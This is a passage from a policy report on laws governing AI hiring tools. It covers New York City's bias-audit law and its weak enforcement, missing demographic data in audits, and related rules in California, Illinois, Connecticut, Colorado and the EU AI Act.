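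If the EEOC withdraws the Uniform Guidelines, as it is reportedly close to doing, the four-fifths rule and the accompanying validation standards will lose their official basis. Judges could still use both, but vendors would no longer have a federal document that defines adequate validation.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 5, 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

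For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law also does not require results by age or disability, two of the main subjects of the Workday case.

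The median test counts the top half of applicants as passing, so it can understate the gap at an employer that interviews only one in ten.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

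The low number does not prove that the other companies broke the law. The city's rules cover only tools that employers rely on heavily, such as a score that outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool is covered. In an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues discuss, Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

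Most published audits reported no apparent breach of the four-fifths rule. But Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could be in breach when the researchers accounted for applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose 200 Black and 200 white people apply, and half of each group state their race. Among those who do, 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55 of 100 white applicants pass, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.91. If only 35 of the other 100 Black applicants pass, compared with 55 of the other 100 white applicants, the true pass rates are 42.5% and 55%, a ratio of 0.77.

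Gerchick and colleagues also criticize audits that used test data instead of real applicants' results, and audits that did not make clear whose data they combined. An employer can often rely on an audit that pools applicants from several companies, so an audit that finds no problem may provide little evidence about that employer's own jobs.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The city department in charge had waited for complaints and received only two. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the city misrouted complaints and checked published audits only superficially, and that the department has agreed to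 most of the recommended changes.

The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a month's use could cost an employer about $44,000 if the city imposed the maximum fines.

Even if this law were perfectly enforced, the training data could go unexamined. Auditors must compare outcomes, but they do not have to ask what the model was trained to predict, which employees' records it learned from, or whether high scorers do better work.

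### Duties in the states and the European Union

The table lists the main rules by the date their hiring duties start.

| Rule | Start date | Main duties | Does it reach the training data or label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 5, 2023 | Yearly independent audit, published results, notice | No, only selection rates and scores |
| California, civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | No discriminatory use of automated tools; records kept for four years | Partly, through the records |
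| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 1, 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect; notice | Not directly, but it bans zip codes as proxies |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 1, 2026; fuller notices from October 1, 2027 | AI is no defense to a discrimination claim; notices must describe the tool and its data | Only through disclosure |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Notice, human review of adverse decisions, records kept for three years | No |
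| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Data checks, documentation, human oversight | Yes |

Illinois and Connecticut mainly confirm that ordinary discrimination law applies to software. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. It also bars them from using one specific feature, the zip code, as a proxy for a protected group. Amazon's experience with its resume tool suggests that a model could still use many other proxies.

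In Connecticut, an employer cannot defend itself by arguing that an automated tool made the decision. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, according to Mills, but testing does not guarantee that an employer will win.

California's regulations similarly make the quality and results of bias testing relevant to a claim. They also treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent. Rules that make bias testing relevant may discourage companies from keeping their tests secret, because a defendant generally cannot rely on a test in court while claiming it is privileged.

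California's record-keeping rule also covers data used to develop or customize a tool for a particular employer, which that employer must keep for four years. For a custom model, these data would include the incumbents' records and the label. Nobody has to check them for bias, but they should still exist if an applicant sues. With a pre-built model, the most important training data may belong to the vendor and fall outside the rule.

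Colorado, by contrast, has reduced employers' obligations. Its 2024 law would have required them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature delayed that law and then replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the new act's effective date as May 14, 2026, but Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that it generally applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. According to Argento, Gordon and Wang's *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*, the remaining requirements are notice, human review and record-keeping, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

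Under the Colorado act, if an applicant proves discrimination under existing law, the vendor and the employer are each liable according to their share of the fault. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that the act voids contract terms that shield either of them from liability for its own discrimination. Without such a rule, a large vendor could write a contract that makes its clients pay for defects in a model they could not inspect. Courts will still have to decide how to divide the fault when a client supplied biased ratings and the vendor trained a model on them without checking them.

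The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. Article 10 requires the developer of such a system to examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent or correct them. The developer must also consider how people collected and labeled the data, and state what it assumes the data measure. For a hiring model, that means explaining why a manager's rating, or a place on the client's list of top performers, is a fair measure of good work.

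The data must also be suitable for the people the system will assess. Employee records cover only applicants who were hired, so a developer would have to explain how far those records can support predictions about everyone else. No American rule in the table requires this.

The article requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and a hiring vendor can normally certify its own compliance without an outside inspector. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, so vendors have a reason to release models before the deadline and then avoid changing them significantly. Since February 2025 the act has banned systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical and safety uses, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment.
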